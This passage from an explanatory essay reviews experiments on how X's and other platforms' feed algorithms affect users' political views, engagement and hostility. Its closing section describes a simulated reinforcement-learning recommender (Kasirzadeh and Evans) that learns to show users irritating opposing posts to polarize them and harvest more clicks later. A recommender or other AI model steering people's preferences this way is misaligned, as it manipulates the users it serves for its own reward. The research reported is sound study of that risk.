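Some participants didn't keep to their assigned feed. In the final survey, 85% said they had used it always or most of the time, and the extension showed 89% compliance among those who installed it. Using the other feed makes the two groups more alike, so it can't have produced the effect. If 15% of each group used the other feed throughout, the groups' use differed by only 70 percentage points, and the effect on people who complied would be about 0.17 SD rather than 0.12.

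About a fifth of the participants dropped out. Those who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to leave (22.7% against 20.9%), which could bias the results if, say, liberals who disliked the algorithm quit. Gauthier and colleagues checked for this using Lee bounds, a method that removes the highest scorers from the group with fewer dropouts until the response rates match, then does the same with the lowest scorers instead. This gives a highest and a lowest estimate of the effect, and they conclude that dropouts do not explain the results.

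The p-values for engagement, policy priorities and the Trump investigations are a bigger concern. They all fall between 0.01 and 0.03, and other reasonable choices might have pushed one or two above 0.05. The combined index is much more reassuring because it reduces many questions to one test, with a p-value of 0.004.

The true effect may still be smaller than 0.12 SD. The standard error of the index is about 0.043, so an estimate had to exceed about 0.085 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, the experiment would usually have missed it, and any significant conservative shift it found would have been an overestimate. The researchers also asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only at the end, so they could adjust for participants' earlier party allegiance but not for their earlier views on these subjects. This makes it harder to rule out that the two groups'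 views already differed by chance.

For the index, turning the algorithm off doesn't seem to fully reverse the effect of turning it on. A difference in significance alone wouldn't establish this, but if the effects were equal and opposite, the two estimates would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05 by my calculation from the published figures. For engagement, the sum is 0.085 with a standard error of about 0.065, so the data are compatible with the engagement gain disappearing when the algorithm is turned off.

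The hardest problem is that users chose their original feed. People on the chronological feed were a little older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that they can't adjust for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. People who deliberately avoided an algorithm might react to it unusually strongly. If so, turning it on would have a smaller effect on everyone else.

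Many of the chronological users had presumably used the algorithm before, since it was the default. If its effects never faded, turning it on again shouldn't have done much. Perhaps those users had stopped using it long ago, or the algorithm had since changed, but the experiment probably didn't measure "initial exposure."

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an earlier experiment, found less change. It assigned people to one of the two timelines for a week, which changed the news they saw but hardly changed their attitudes to the platform and its information. The experiment did not cover the same political issues, and a week gave people much less time to build up a different list of accounts.

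The result also comes from one country, one summer and one platform under one owner. Elon Musk had bought Twitter the previous autumn, and he endorsed Donald Trump a year after the experiment. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that the shift was probably a by-product of ranking by engagement, which happened to favour conservative posts in that setting. If he is right, the same algorithm could move people to the left in a country where left-wing posts attract more replies. The experiment can't distinguish his explanation from a deliberate political preference in the code.

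### A shift to the right and the gap between parties

The shift to the right probably wasn't equal among all users. When Gauthier and colleagues split the sample by party, the change appeared among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions barely moved. If Republicans become more conservative and Democrats stay where they are, the gap between them grows, which is issue polarization. The sample was too small to test the difference between the parties reliably, so this is only suggestive. Still, "no effect on polarization" is too broad a summary, because the null result concerns only affective polarization and partisanship.

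That null result is fairly precise. The estimated effect of turning the algorithm on was −0.004 SD, and its p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03. But the measure was available for only 3,337 people. They included nearly all the Democrats but only 1,059 of the 2,659 Republicans and independents, so the measure must be missing for most independents, who belong to the half of the sample whose opinions moved.

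Feelings towards parties may also change more slowly than opinions about this month's news. However, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that outside researchers changed these feelings on X within about a week by moving hostile posts up or down the feed.

The experiment is the best evidence so far for one part of Stuart Russell's argument, that a working recommender can change what its users think as well as what they look at. It doesn't show that X gained anything from changing their opinions. Engagement and conservative opinions both rose, but showing people more popular and entertaining posts would raise engagement even if nobody's politics changed. The researchers didn't measure whether the people who changed their minds became more active or easier to predict.

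### Political reach on Twitter in 2020

The algorithm's tilt towards the right is older than Musk's ownership. When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on a chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared these users with a sample of those who had the ranked feed, between April and August 2020. For any set of tweets, they calculated

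amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological users reached) − 1

A value of 0% means a tweet is equally likely to reach people in both groups, and 100% means ranking doubles its reach.

They applied this to 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. In six of them, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. In Germany, there was no significant difference. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

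For individual politicians, however, Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between party and how much ranking amplified their tweets. Both results can hold because a person who sees tweets from several of a party's politicians counts only once toward the party's audience. Suppose two politicians from one party reach the same 100 people on the chronological feed, and ranking lets each reach a separate 200. Each politician's reach doubles, but the party's quadruples, from 100 to 400. If two politicians from another party start with separate audiences of 100 and end up reaching the same 200 people, each politician's reach also doubles, but the party's stays at 200. The right's advantage may therefore come from how its politicians' audiences overlap rather than from greater amplification of each right-wing politician.

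The study also gives evidence on whether algorithms favour political extremes. In countries with sizeable far-left or far-right parties, such as Spain, Germany and France, ranking generally amplified those parties less than moderate ones. The results for American news were less clear and varied with the media ratings used. With one set of ratings, ranking favoured partisan outlets over centrist ones and the right slightly over the left. With another, left-wing outlets had the lowest amplification, at 10.5%, and most other categories differed little.

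These figures measure reach, not opinion. Twitter's control group would also have been ideal for studying opinion, because its members had been randomly kept off the ranked feed for four years. A political survey of that group would have avoided the self-selection in Gauthier's experiment and could have picked up the lasting effects that switching the algorithm off can't reveal. Interference between users was a problem here too, and Huszár and colleagues expect it made their estimates too low.

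### Hostile posts and what users say they want

Politicians' tweets are a small part of a feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied all the tweets at the top of the feed. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

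The political tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan than those in the chronological feed and more often expressed hostility to the other side (both by 0.24 SD). They also expressed much more anger (0.75 SD). After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side.

This is compatible with Gauthier's null result on affective polarization, because Milli and colleagues asked people how each tweet made them feel about the other side moments after they had read it. Slight irritation at a tweet may be gone by the evening, and the researchers say the effects might not last.

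They also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. People rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (by 0.06 SD), but rated its political tweets *lower* than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so their engagement didn't match what they said they valued. A recommender trained on engagement counts an angry reply as a success whether or not the user wanted the tweet. The problem seems to have persisted. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a newer study, which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

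Showing people the tweets they say they want can reduce their exposure to political opponents. Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by these ratings and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it dropped tweets by the user's opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. With so few tweets to choose from, the researchers couldn't test whether people would have welcomed polite ones from their opponents.

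Milli and colleagues also point out that the algorithm influences even the chronological feed, because people follow accounts it has shown them. Gauthier's experiment later supported this. An audit that compares the two feeds therefore probably underestimates how much the algorithm has changed what people see. Huszár's comparison has this problem less than most, since his chronological users had never had the ranked feed.

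### X's ranking since 2023

X has since replaced the system that Gauthier and Milli studied. The company published much of the old code in spring 2023. According to NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 times as much. This formula rewarded posts that started arguments or friendly conversations, but it gave a large negative weight to reports and other complaints.

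In January 2026, X published the code of a new system built on the transformer architecture of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*. The old system used hundreds of hand-designed signals, while the new one uses a single model that learns what to recommend from each user's engagement history. According to the documentation quoted in helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, X removed "every single hand-engineered feature". The new system still ranks posts by predicted engagement, whether or not they come from accounts the user follows.

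X kept changing its feed algorithm during the year. In July it fixed a fault that may have shown users too many posts from accounts they didn't follow, according to MediaPost's *X: Fixed Coding Glitch May Make App Less Of A 'Battleground'* (2026). Gauthier's participants would have found new activists to follow through such posts, so a fault like this could change the size of the effect even if the ranking formula stayed the same.

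In August X also released the working weights. Copying a link to a post now counts about 40 times as much as liking it (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). The release included the code that filters out problematic posts. A new tool lets regular posters see how the ranking system has treated their account (Pensler, *Auf GitHub*). In October Musk announced two more changes, which *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (Tom's Guide) describes as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies.

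The 2023 estimates may therefore be wrong for today's X in size or even in direction. The published weights aren't enough to tell, because they show how much a copied link counts but not whether people copy links to conservative posts more often than to liberal ones. That depends on what users post and how others respond. The effect of follows is more likely to have survived the redesign, since the "For you" feed still shows people accounts they don't follow, which they can then choose to follow.

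## Experiments that rerank feeds to reduce political hostility

Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two feeds that X already offered. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) points out that companies rarely help outsiders test other feeds. Several teams have therefore used a browser extension, a small program that people install in Chrome or Edge to alter web pages before they see them.

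Two of these teams set out to change how people feel about their political opponents. Most of the earlier experiments altered a feed in a general way, such as making it chronological, and then looked for political side effects. Experiments that choose content for its likely effect on users give a better idea of how much a feed can influence people when it is designed to do so.

### Changing the feed inside the browser

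When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests a batch of posts from X's server. The extension intercepts the batch and sends the text to the researchers' server, where a model scores each post. The extension then displays the posts in a new order. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, recommends keeping the delay short so that the site feels normal. The delay is usually between one and three seconds, and researchers add the same delay for the control group.

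X's own recommender still chooses posts and learns from what the user does. The extension can rearrange only the posts that X has sent, although it can also insert posts that the researchers collected elsewhere. It doesn't work in phone apps.

### Ten days on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used an extension to move hostile political posts up or down the "For You" feed. They recruited American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed the study. Science published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

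A language model picked out the political posts and checked each one for eight features:

- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to bipartisanship
- social distrust
- a wish to keep one's distance from the other side
- biased judgement of politicized facts

A post with at least four of these counted as hostile. By that standard, a third of the political posts that participants saw were hostile, or 10.6% of everything in their feeds.

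In two separate experiments, the extension only recorded data for three days, then changed the treated participants' feeds for the next seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts so far down that treated participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it raised exposure to hostile posts by 23% by inserting some from other participants' feeds, chosen to match the user's own politics.

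The day after the experiment, participants rated the opposing party on a 100-degree feeling thermometer. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer towards it than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees cooler (0.17 to 4.79). The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of past growth in partisan animosity in the United States.

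Each result is only just significant, with a standard error of about one degree, so the true effects could easily be smaller than the published ones. But chance is unlikely to have produced both results in the predicted directions, since combining the two tests gives a p-value of about 0.003. Answers to short questions that the extension placed in the feed also shifted, by 3.24 degrees warmer and 2.56 degrees cooler. Participants probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% said the extension had made no difference to their experience of X.

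The two experiments differed in how many posts they changed. The average participant viewed 158 posts a day, so the first experiment removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day and the second added roughly four. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, four extra posts should have cooled them by about half a degree instead of two and a half. The larger estimate could be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes half a degree. Hostile posts from a stranger's feed may also have more effect than the ones a person is used to.

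Nobody knows how long the change lasted. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, but the survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello told Scientific American that the effects might dissipate or compound over time.

In *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, says he thinks this result challenges the null results on Facebook. Walter Quattrociocchi argues in the same article that the findings can be reconciled, because changing whose posts people see often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. Nyhan's experiment fits this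 explanation, since it pushed down posts from like-minded sources regardless of their content. Facebook's chronological feed fits less well, since it was much less uncivil and still didn't detectably change polarization. However, its extra political and untrustworthy posts may have offset the benefit.

### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the same method on a much larger scale. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose better ranking algorithms. A panel of academics helped choose three, and the organizers added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to one of the five rankings or to a control group, and the extension altered their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025.

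*Uprank Bridging* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* both reorder posts and comments without adding or removing any. The first moves up those in which classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit detect qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The second also moves down those that contain insults, attacks on people's identity or moral outrage.

The other three bring in new posts. *Diverse Approval* replaces posts about politics and social issues with other posts on those subjects that both parties should like. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would find each post, and a post needs a rating of at least 3 for both. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed. Its posts might feature a well-known liberal who is sceptical about immigration, or report that Texas produces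 more solar energy than California. *Add News* inserts stories from 95 reliable news outlets, a quarter of them left-leaning, half moderate and a quarter right-leaning, on subjects similar to those the person already sees. These stories make up at most 15% of the person's daily posts.

| Ranking | Affective polarization (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
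| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level. The two rankings with a significant effect on polarization look best, but the experiment was too small to show that they are better than the others. Inaccurate ratings from the language model may also have weakened the effect of Diverse Approval. Nobody had systematically checked those ratings against real people's.

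Stray and colleagues pooled all five rankings, as they had planned in advance, and found that affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. Their index combines thermometer ratings with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the two parties shrank by 1.48 degrees, from a typical gap of about 40. This change is not significant at the 5% level (interval roughly −3.0 to +0.1). Stray and colleagues compare it to two and a half years of the national trend, but it is also less than 4% of the gap.

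(These two figures don't quite match. The thermometer gap has an SD of 35 degrees, so 1.48 degrees is 0.042 SD. The index seems to average several standardized answers without rescaling the result, which would make its effect look smaller.)

About half of the 1.48-degree fall came from people feeling colder towards their own party rather than warmer towards the other. The result is therefore less similar to Piccardi's than it appears, because Piccardi's two-degree change covers only feelings about opponents.

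The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Even Add News didn't make people better informed, though the estimates for knowledge are imprecise. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

People also liked their feeds slightly less. Stray and colleagues asked participants whether, on each site, they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience, or seen something they considered bad for the world. Their answers worsened by 0.038 SD overall, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, one reason could be that reading more news about the other side is depressing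 even when it makes people less hostile.

This effect is small for a deliberate effort to change people, with expert advice and the freedom to replace part of the feed, but it isn't an upper limit. The researchers chose what to promote based on theory and earlier experiments, and they didn't adjust any of the rankings in response to its results. A platform could try thousands of variations, measure how users' feelings changed, and keep whatever worked.

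### Testing the result

The pooled effect on polarization has a p-value of about 0.02. Stray and colleagues planned ten primary outcomes, and a strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The worsening of people's experience would meet that threshold, but the fall in polarization would not. All five rankings reduced estimated polarization, which is reassuring, but they share a control group. If that group became more polarized for some other reason, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarization.

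The number of survey responses also fell, from 16,823 in the first survey to 5,700 just before the election and 3,739 in the last survey in January. Those who remained were presumably more patient than most, but the rankings don't seem to have caused people to drop out, since treated and untreated participants completed the later surveys at similar rates. The analysis leaves out anyone who removed the extension within a week, which shouldn't bias the comparison because nobody's feed changed during the first two weeks.

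Democrats and people who leaned Democratic made up 62% of the sample, but the estimated fall in polarization was similar among Democrats (0.026 SD) and everyone else (0.032 SD). The requirements for taking part are a more serious limitation. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer and be willing to install software that reads their feeds. The team contacted more than 250,000 people to get its sample.

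The treatment was also shorter than "six months" suggests. The two rankings based on Jigsaw's classifiers started in early September, but technical problems delayed the other three until October, and on Facebook until 21 October. By the last survey, people with those three rankings had used them for about three months. The extension was still running during that survey, so the survey can't show whether any effects would have lasted after the feeds returned to normal.

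### Minutes gained and lost

Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These changes are small because participants averaged only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in a desktop browser. As a share of the time spent on each site, active time fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by 11% on X. Total time across the three fell by about 2%, which was not quite significant.

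These figures seem to describe only two of the five rankings. They nearly match the figures Stray and colleagues report separately for "Uprank Bridging" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" combined. This is probably because the pooled analysis matched people by the date their treatment began. It gave the control group a September start date, like those two rankings, so the rankings that began in October had almost no controls. A simple average of all five gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and only +0.13 on X. The polarization result used a different method and doesn't have this problem.

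The phrase "without sacrificing engagement" in the paper's title is too generous for Facebook, where four of the five rankings reduced active time. It is about right for the same four rankings on X, where their estimates are all positive. The exception on both sites was Diverse Approval, which cut active time on X by half a minute, about a sixth. The researchers say they don't know why the platforms differ. The gains on X suggest that a ranking built for engagement can fail to maximize it, since X presumably wanted the extra time.

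### Does hostility keep people scrolling?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed many things about a feed at once, so it can't isolate how hostile posts affect use. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) tested this effect directly in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In summer 2022, 742 people installed an extension that, for six weeks, hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen part of the group. The extension hid any text that a classifier estimated at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

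Hiding these posts led people to use the platforms less. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), an article by one of the researchers, reports that people spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook and saw and clicked on fewer ads there. Across the three platforms, an index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, with the largest effect on Facebook and the smallest on YouTube. The mix of subjects in people's feeds hardly changed, so the drop wasn't simply due to seeing less politics. Some of the lost time went to other social media, such as Reddit.

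The extension itself may have annoyed people. The team has since registered a separate trial, *Perception of browser extension* (2026), to test whether delays in loading Facebook affect users' experience. Pilot evidence suggested that they don't, and the researchers plan to adjust their earlier estimates if the trial shows that they do. Hiding comments also leaves people with less to read, which could reduce use even if the hidden comments were harmless.

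A survey experiment with 4,120 people avoids these problems and supports the same conclusion. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. But when the researchers asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts again, they found that some of the toxic posts had made people worse off. Milli and colleagues found a similar mismatch on Twitter between what people engaged with and what they valued.

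For all six weeks, the platforms' recommenders kept sending treated users as much toxic content as they sent everyone else. Treated users could no longer click on the hidden posts, so a system that learns from clicks might have sent them fewer. On this evidence, the feedback loop between clicks and toxic content is slow or weak, at least over that period.

Other experiments have had less consistent results. Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant change in engagement in their 2024 preprint. In the published version, according to ScienceBlog, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. In the preprint, political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Some of the engagement with hostile posts may therefore be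 due to their political content rather than their hostility.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) covers two trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the second, in 2023 and 2024, a classifier scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and Nextdoor filtered offensive ones out of the newsfeed. The researchers tested whether this led people to visit more, join more conversations or write fewer offensive posts and comments. As the title indicates, behaviour didn't change. A trial this size should detect much smaller effects than one with 742 people, and it changed the product itself rather than how a browser displayed it. But offensive posts may do less to draw people to Nextdoor than to Facebook or X.

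Researchers compared three feeds on Bluesky, an open network that lets outsiders build their own: one ranked by engagement, one in chronological order, and one designed to limit extreme posts. The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and made users think their network was more hostile to the other party, but it didn't significantly change how much they posted, liked or shared, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026).

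Hostile content probably increases use on Facebook enough for a company to notice, but a calmer feed does not always lose users. On X, Piccardi's feed with fewer hostile posts reduced the time people spent, while "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" increased it. The second ranking also moved constructive posts up, which may have compensated for the toxic posts it moved down.

### What a platform-wide change might do

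Stray and colleagues expect that polarization would fall further if a platform adopted one of their rankings for everybody. They give three reasons: the extension couldn't rerank feeds on phones, users who became less polarized would share less polarizing material with their friends, and politicians, journalists and other creators would change what they post to do well under the new ranking.

Every participant reported doing at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. If the effect is proportional to the share of use that the ranking covers, extending the ranking to phones would multiply it by at most 3.3, from 0.027 SD to 0.09 SD. The gain would be much smaller for someone who already does most of their scrolling on a computer.

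The evidence is mixed on whether people who see less toxic content also post less of it. In the toxicity experiment, people whose extension hid toxic posts wrote posts that were less toxic, which is the kind of contagion Stray and colleagues have in mind. The filters on Nextdoor had no such effect. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), another large experiment, separates two reasons why people might share fewer toxic posts. They might see fewer posts in total, or be less likely to share a toxic one. The fall in viewing contributed more. That can't explain the result of the toxicity experiment, which measured the average toxicity of people's posts, not how many they wrote, but it is a reason to be careful with claims about contagion based on totals.

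Changes in what creators produce could matter most, and they are the hardest effect to study. Stray and colleagues cite theoretical work and observations of publishers adapting to algorithms. Their own experiment provides no evidence about this adaptation, because a few thousand people with an extension are too small an audience for any politician to notice. The experiment also doesn't show that the effects of a new ranking are "permanent, and potentially compounding", as claimed on the project's website.

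Members of the team are now building recommenders for Bluesky and related networks, where anyone will be able to choose a feed of this kind. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, argue that such networks let independent researchers change the recommendation system itself instead of altering its output in the browser. This should let experiments cover phone apps too. Testing whether creators respond to the new feed would still require a large share of a network's users to adopt it.

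## How large is the incentive to change users?

Even rankings built to soften people's feelings about their political opponents changed those feelings only slightly. This doesn't show that platforms have little to gain from changing their users, because the size of the change doesn't measure how much a platform gains from it.

Take a video app and a user who watches a chess video now and then. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

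- How far the app could move him. The right sequence of videos might turn him into a chess enthusiast.
- How far the present recommender does move him. It may only repeat whatever he clicked on last week.
- How much the app's objective gains if he changes. An enthusiast might watch for an extra hour a week, or might leave the app and join a club.
- Whether training can discover that gain. If the extra hour comes in March and the videos that caused it came in January, a system that learns only from immediate clicks won't connect them.

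Stuart Russell's claim that recommenders have learnt to change people is true only if all four are more than trivial. Most experiments on real platforms measured only how much current systems change people.

### How far a recommender could move people

Performative power is the largest average change in behaviour that a platform could cause by switching from its present algorithm to one of a given set of alternatives. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, applied the idea to web search. If q is one of n searches, a₀ is the present arrangement of results and a is an alternative, then

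PP = max over a of (1/n) Σ_q E | z_a₀(q) − z_a(q) |

where z is 1 if the person clicks on a particular result and 0 if not. Nobody has to try every alternative. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), the measured effect of any single one is a lower bound.

From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 volunteers used a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results before they saw them. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places lowered the rate by 27 percentage points.

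That is a lot of influence over behaviour, but it needn't involve any change in what people want, since they tend to click on whatever comes first. The experiment even assumes that rearranging the results of one search has no effect on how the person responds to the next, which rules out lasting change.

The results also suggest how a ranking can confirm itself. In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks, so a system that took clicks at face value would find support for whichever order it had used. (Google's usual top result did get more clicks from first place than the others did, so the ranking also reflects relevance.)

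Changes in taste are harder to measure. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) collects laboratory results that might apply to recommenders. People often come to like what they see repeatedly, but they also tire of things. In one experiment with pictures of invented products, each extra exposure raised a design's rating by 0.2 on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another, people's happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points out of 100 over three 15-second viewings.

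Neither result can be extrapolated to a year of scrolling. If every exposure added 0.2 points, thirty exposures would take a design from the bottom of the scale to the top. The laboratory work makes it plausible that a recommender could shift tastes, but it doesn't establish by how much, or even whether repetition would make people like something more or less.

### Amazon's book reviewers

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) examines Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 for a long-run effect of a real recommender. It uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which is meant to capture how much effort it takes for someone to show that they no longer like a category of book.

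A reader's score in a category, such as thrillers, is the sum of their star ratings in a given period, with each book weighted by how closely it belongs to the category. The reader's normal range is within two standard deviations of their recent average score. When the score goes from above this range to below it, the reader counts as having changed preferences, and the barrier is the sum of the scores in between.

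After allowing for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the twenty years. Taken literally, this means it became harder for Amazon users to change their tastes.

The study has serious limits. Rystrøm states most of them and concludes that it is no "smoking gun". Only just over 50,000 of roughly 15 million users had rated enough books and changed their preferences in the required way, so the result describes very active reviewers. It leaves out anyone whose tastes had become completely stuck, because the barrier could be measured only for users who crossed the range. There are few observations from the early years. Amazon's recommender also probably learns more from what people buy and browse than from their ratings.

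The barrier adds up star ratings, so it would rise if reviewers became more generous. There is also no comparison group of readers who used Amazon without recommendations, so changes in the catalogue or in who writes reviews could have produced the trend. And even if the recommender did make tastes harder to change, we can't tell from the ratings whether Amazon earned anything from it.

### What a change in users is worth

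Let V(R, u) be the engagement that recommender R gets from users in state u. Suppose R₀ is a simpler recommender, u₀ is the state users would be in after a year with R₀, and u₁ is their state after a year with R. Then

tailoring gain = V(R, u₀) − V(R₀, u₀)

steering gain = V(R, u₁) − V(R, u₀)

The two add up to V(R, u₁) − V(R₀, u₀), which is the difference between the groups in an ordinary experiment. The total alone doesn't show how much each contributes. On Spotify, the gain from personalized podcast suggestions seemed to be mostly tailoring, because it faded after the trial. The drop in time spent on Facebook when an extension hid toxic posts could also be a loss of tailoring, if the posts suited tastes people already had. The steering gain can be negative if a recommender bores its users or puts them off.

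An attitude survey measures the distance between u₀ and u₁. What that distance is worth to a recommender depends on where its users start. If someone clicks on an item with probability p, the uncertainty about the click, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Click probability | Entropy (bits) | Change in entropy | Extra clicks per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.55 | 1 → 0.993 | −0.007 | 5 |
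| 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.469 → 0.286 | −0.183 | 5 |
| 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.081 → 0.141 | +0.06 | 1 |

The first two rows show the same five-point shift, but the shift in the second row removes about 25 times as much uncertainty. That difference has a large effect on a predictor's score if, as is common in training, the score depends on the probability the predictor gave to each actual outcome, but a company paid per click gets five extra clicks in either case.

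The last row is closer to a real feed, where people engage with about 1% of what they see. Doubling such a low click rate gives the platform twice as many clicks but makes the user less predictable, as measured in bits.

Small average effects on attitudes don't limit how large the incentive could be either. Suppose a feed moves 3% of its users by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. The average effect is 0.03 SD, about what the reranking experiments found. If those 3% used to spend an average amount of time on the app and now spend 50% more, total time rises by 1.5%, which is four times the increase in viewing hours that Netflix got from its improvements in early 2025. The 3% and the 50% are invented. One could just as easily invent a case in which everybody's opinions move a long way and nobody's use of the app changes, and the attitude experiments don't provide enough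 information to distinguish between the two.

### Next clicks and later clicks

A recommender trained only on immediate clicks has no direct incentive to change its users. If chess videos it recommends in January lead someone to watch more in March, its training gives the January recommendations no credit for the extra viewing.

Reinforcement learning can give them that credit. It trains a policy to maximize a running total of rewards,

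r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the present recommendation, r₁ the reward from the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the present recommendation counts. If γ is close to 1, rewards many steps later count almost as much.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that can get more clicks in the long run by steering its users. A simulated user sees 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each right-wing post irritates this user, who then clicks on left-wing posts more often, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way.

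Suppose one right-wing post raises the probability from 40% to 42%. Showing that post first loses 0.3 clicks on average, because it earns 0.1 and a left-wing post would have earned 0.4. It then adds 0.02 clicks to each of the 29 posts that follow, or 0.58 in total. A system that counts all thirty posts equally therefore sees a net gain of 0.28 clicks, while one that counts only the next click sees a loss of 0.3.

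Kasirzadeh and Evans used a γ of 0.999, and their recommender learnt a three-stage strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the posts to identify which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, although the user clicked on few of them. In the second half it showed the newly polarized user posts from their own side. It didn't use this strategy on centrists, whom the simulation made impossible to polarize.

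They call this "user tampering" and separate two conditions. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its reward by influencing the user's preferences, which requires a steering gain to exist. The system "exploits" tampering if its trained policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no such influence. This requires training to find the steering gain.

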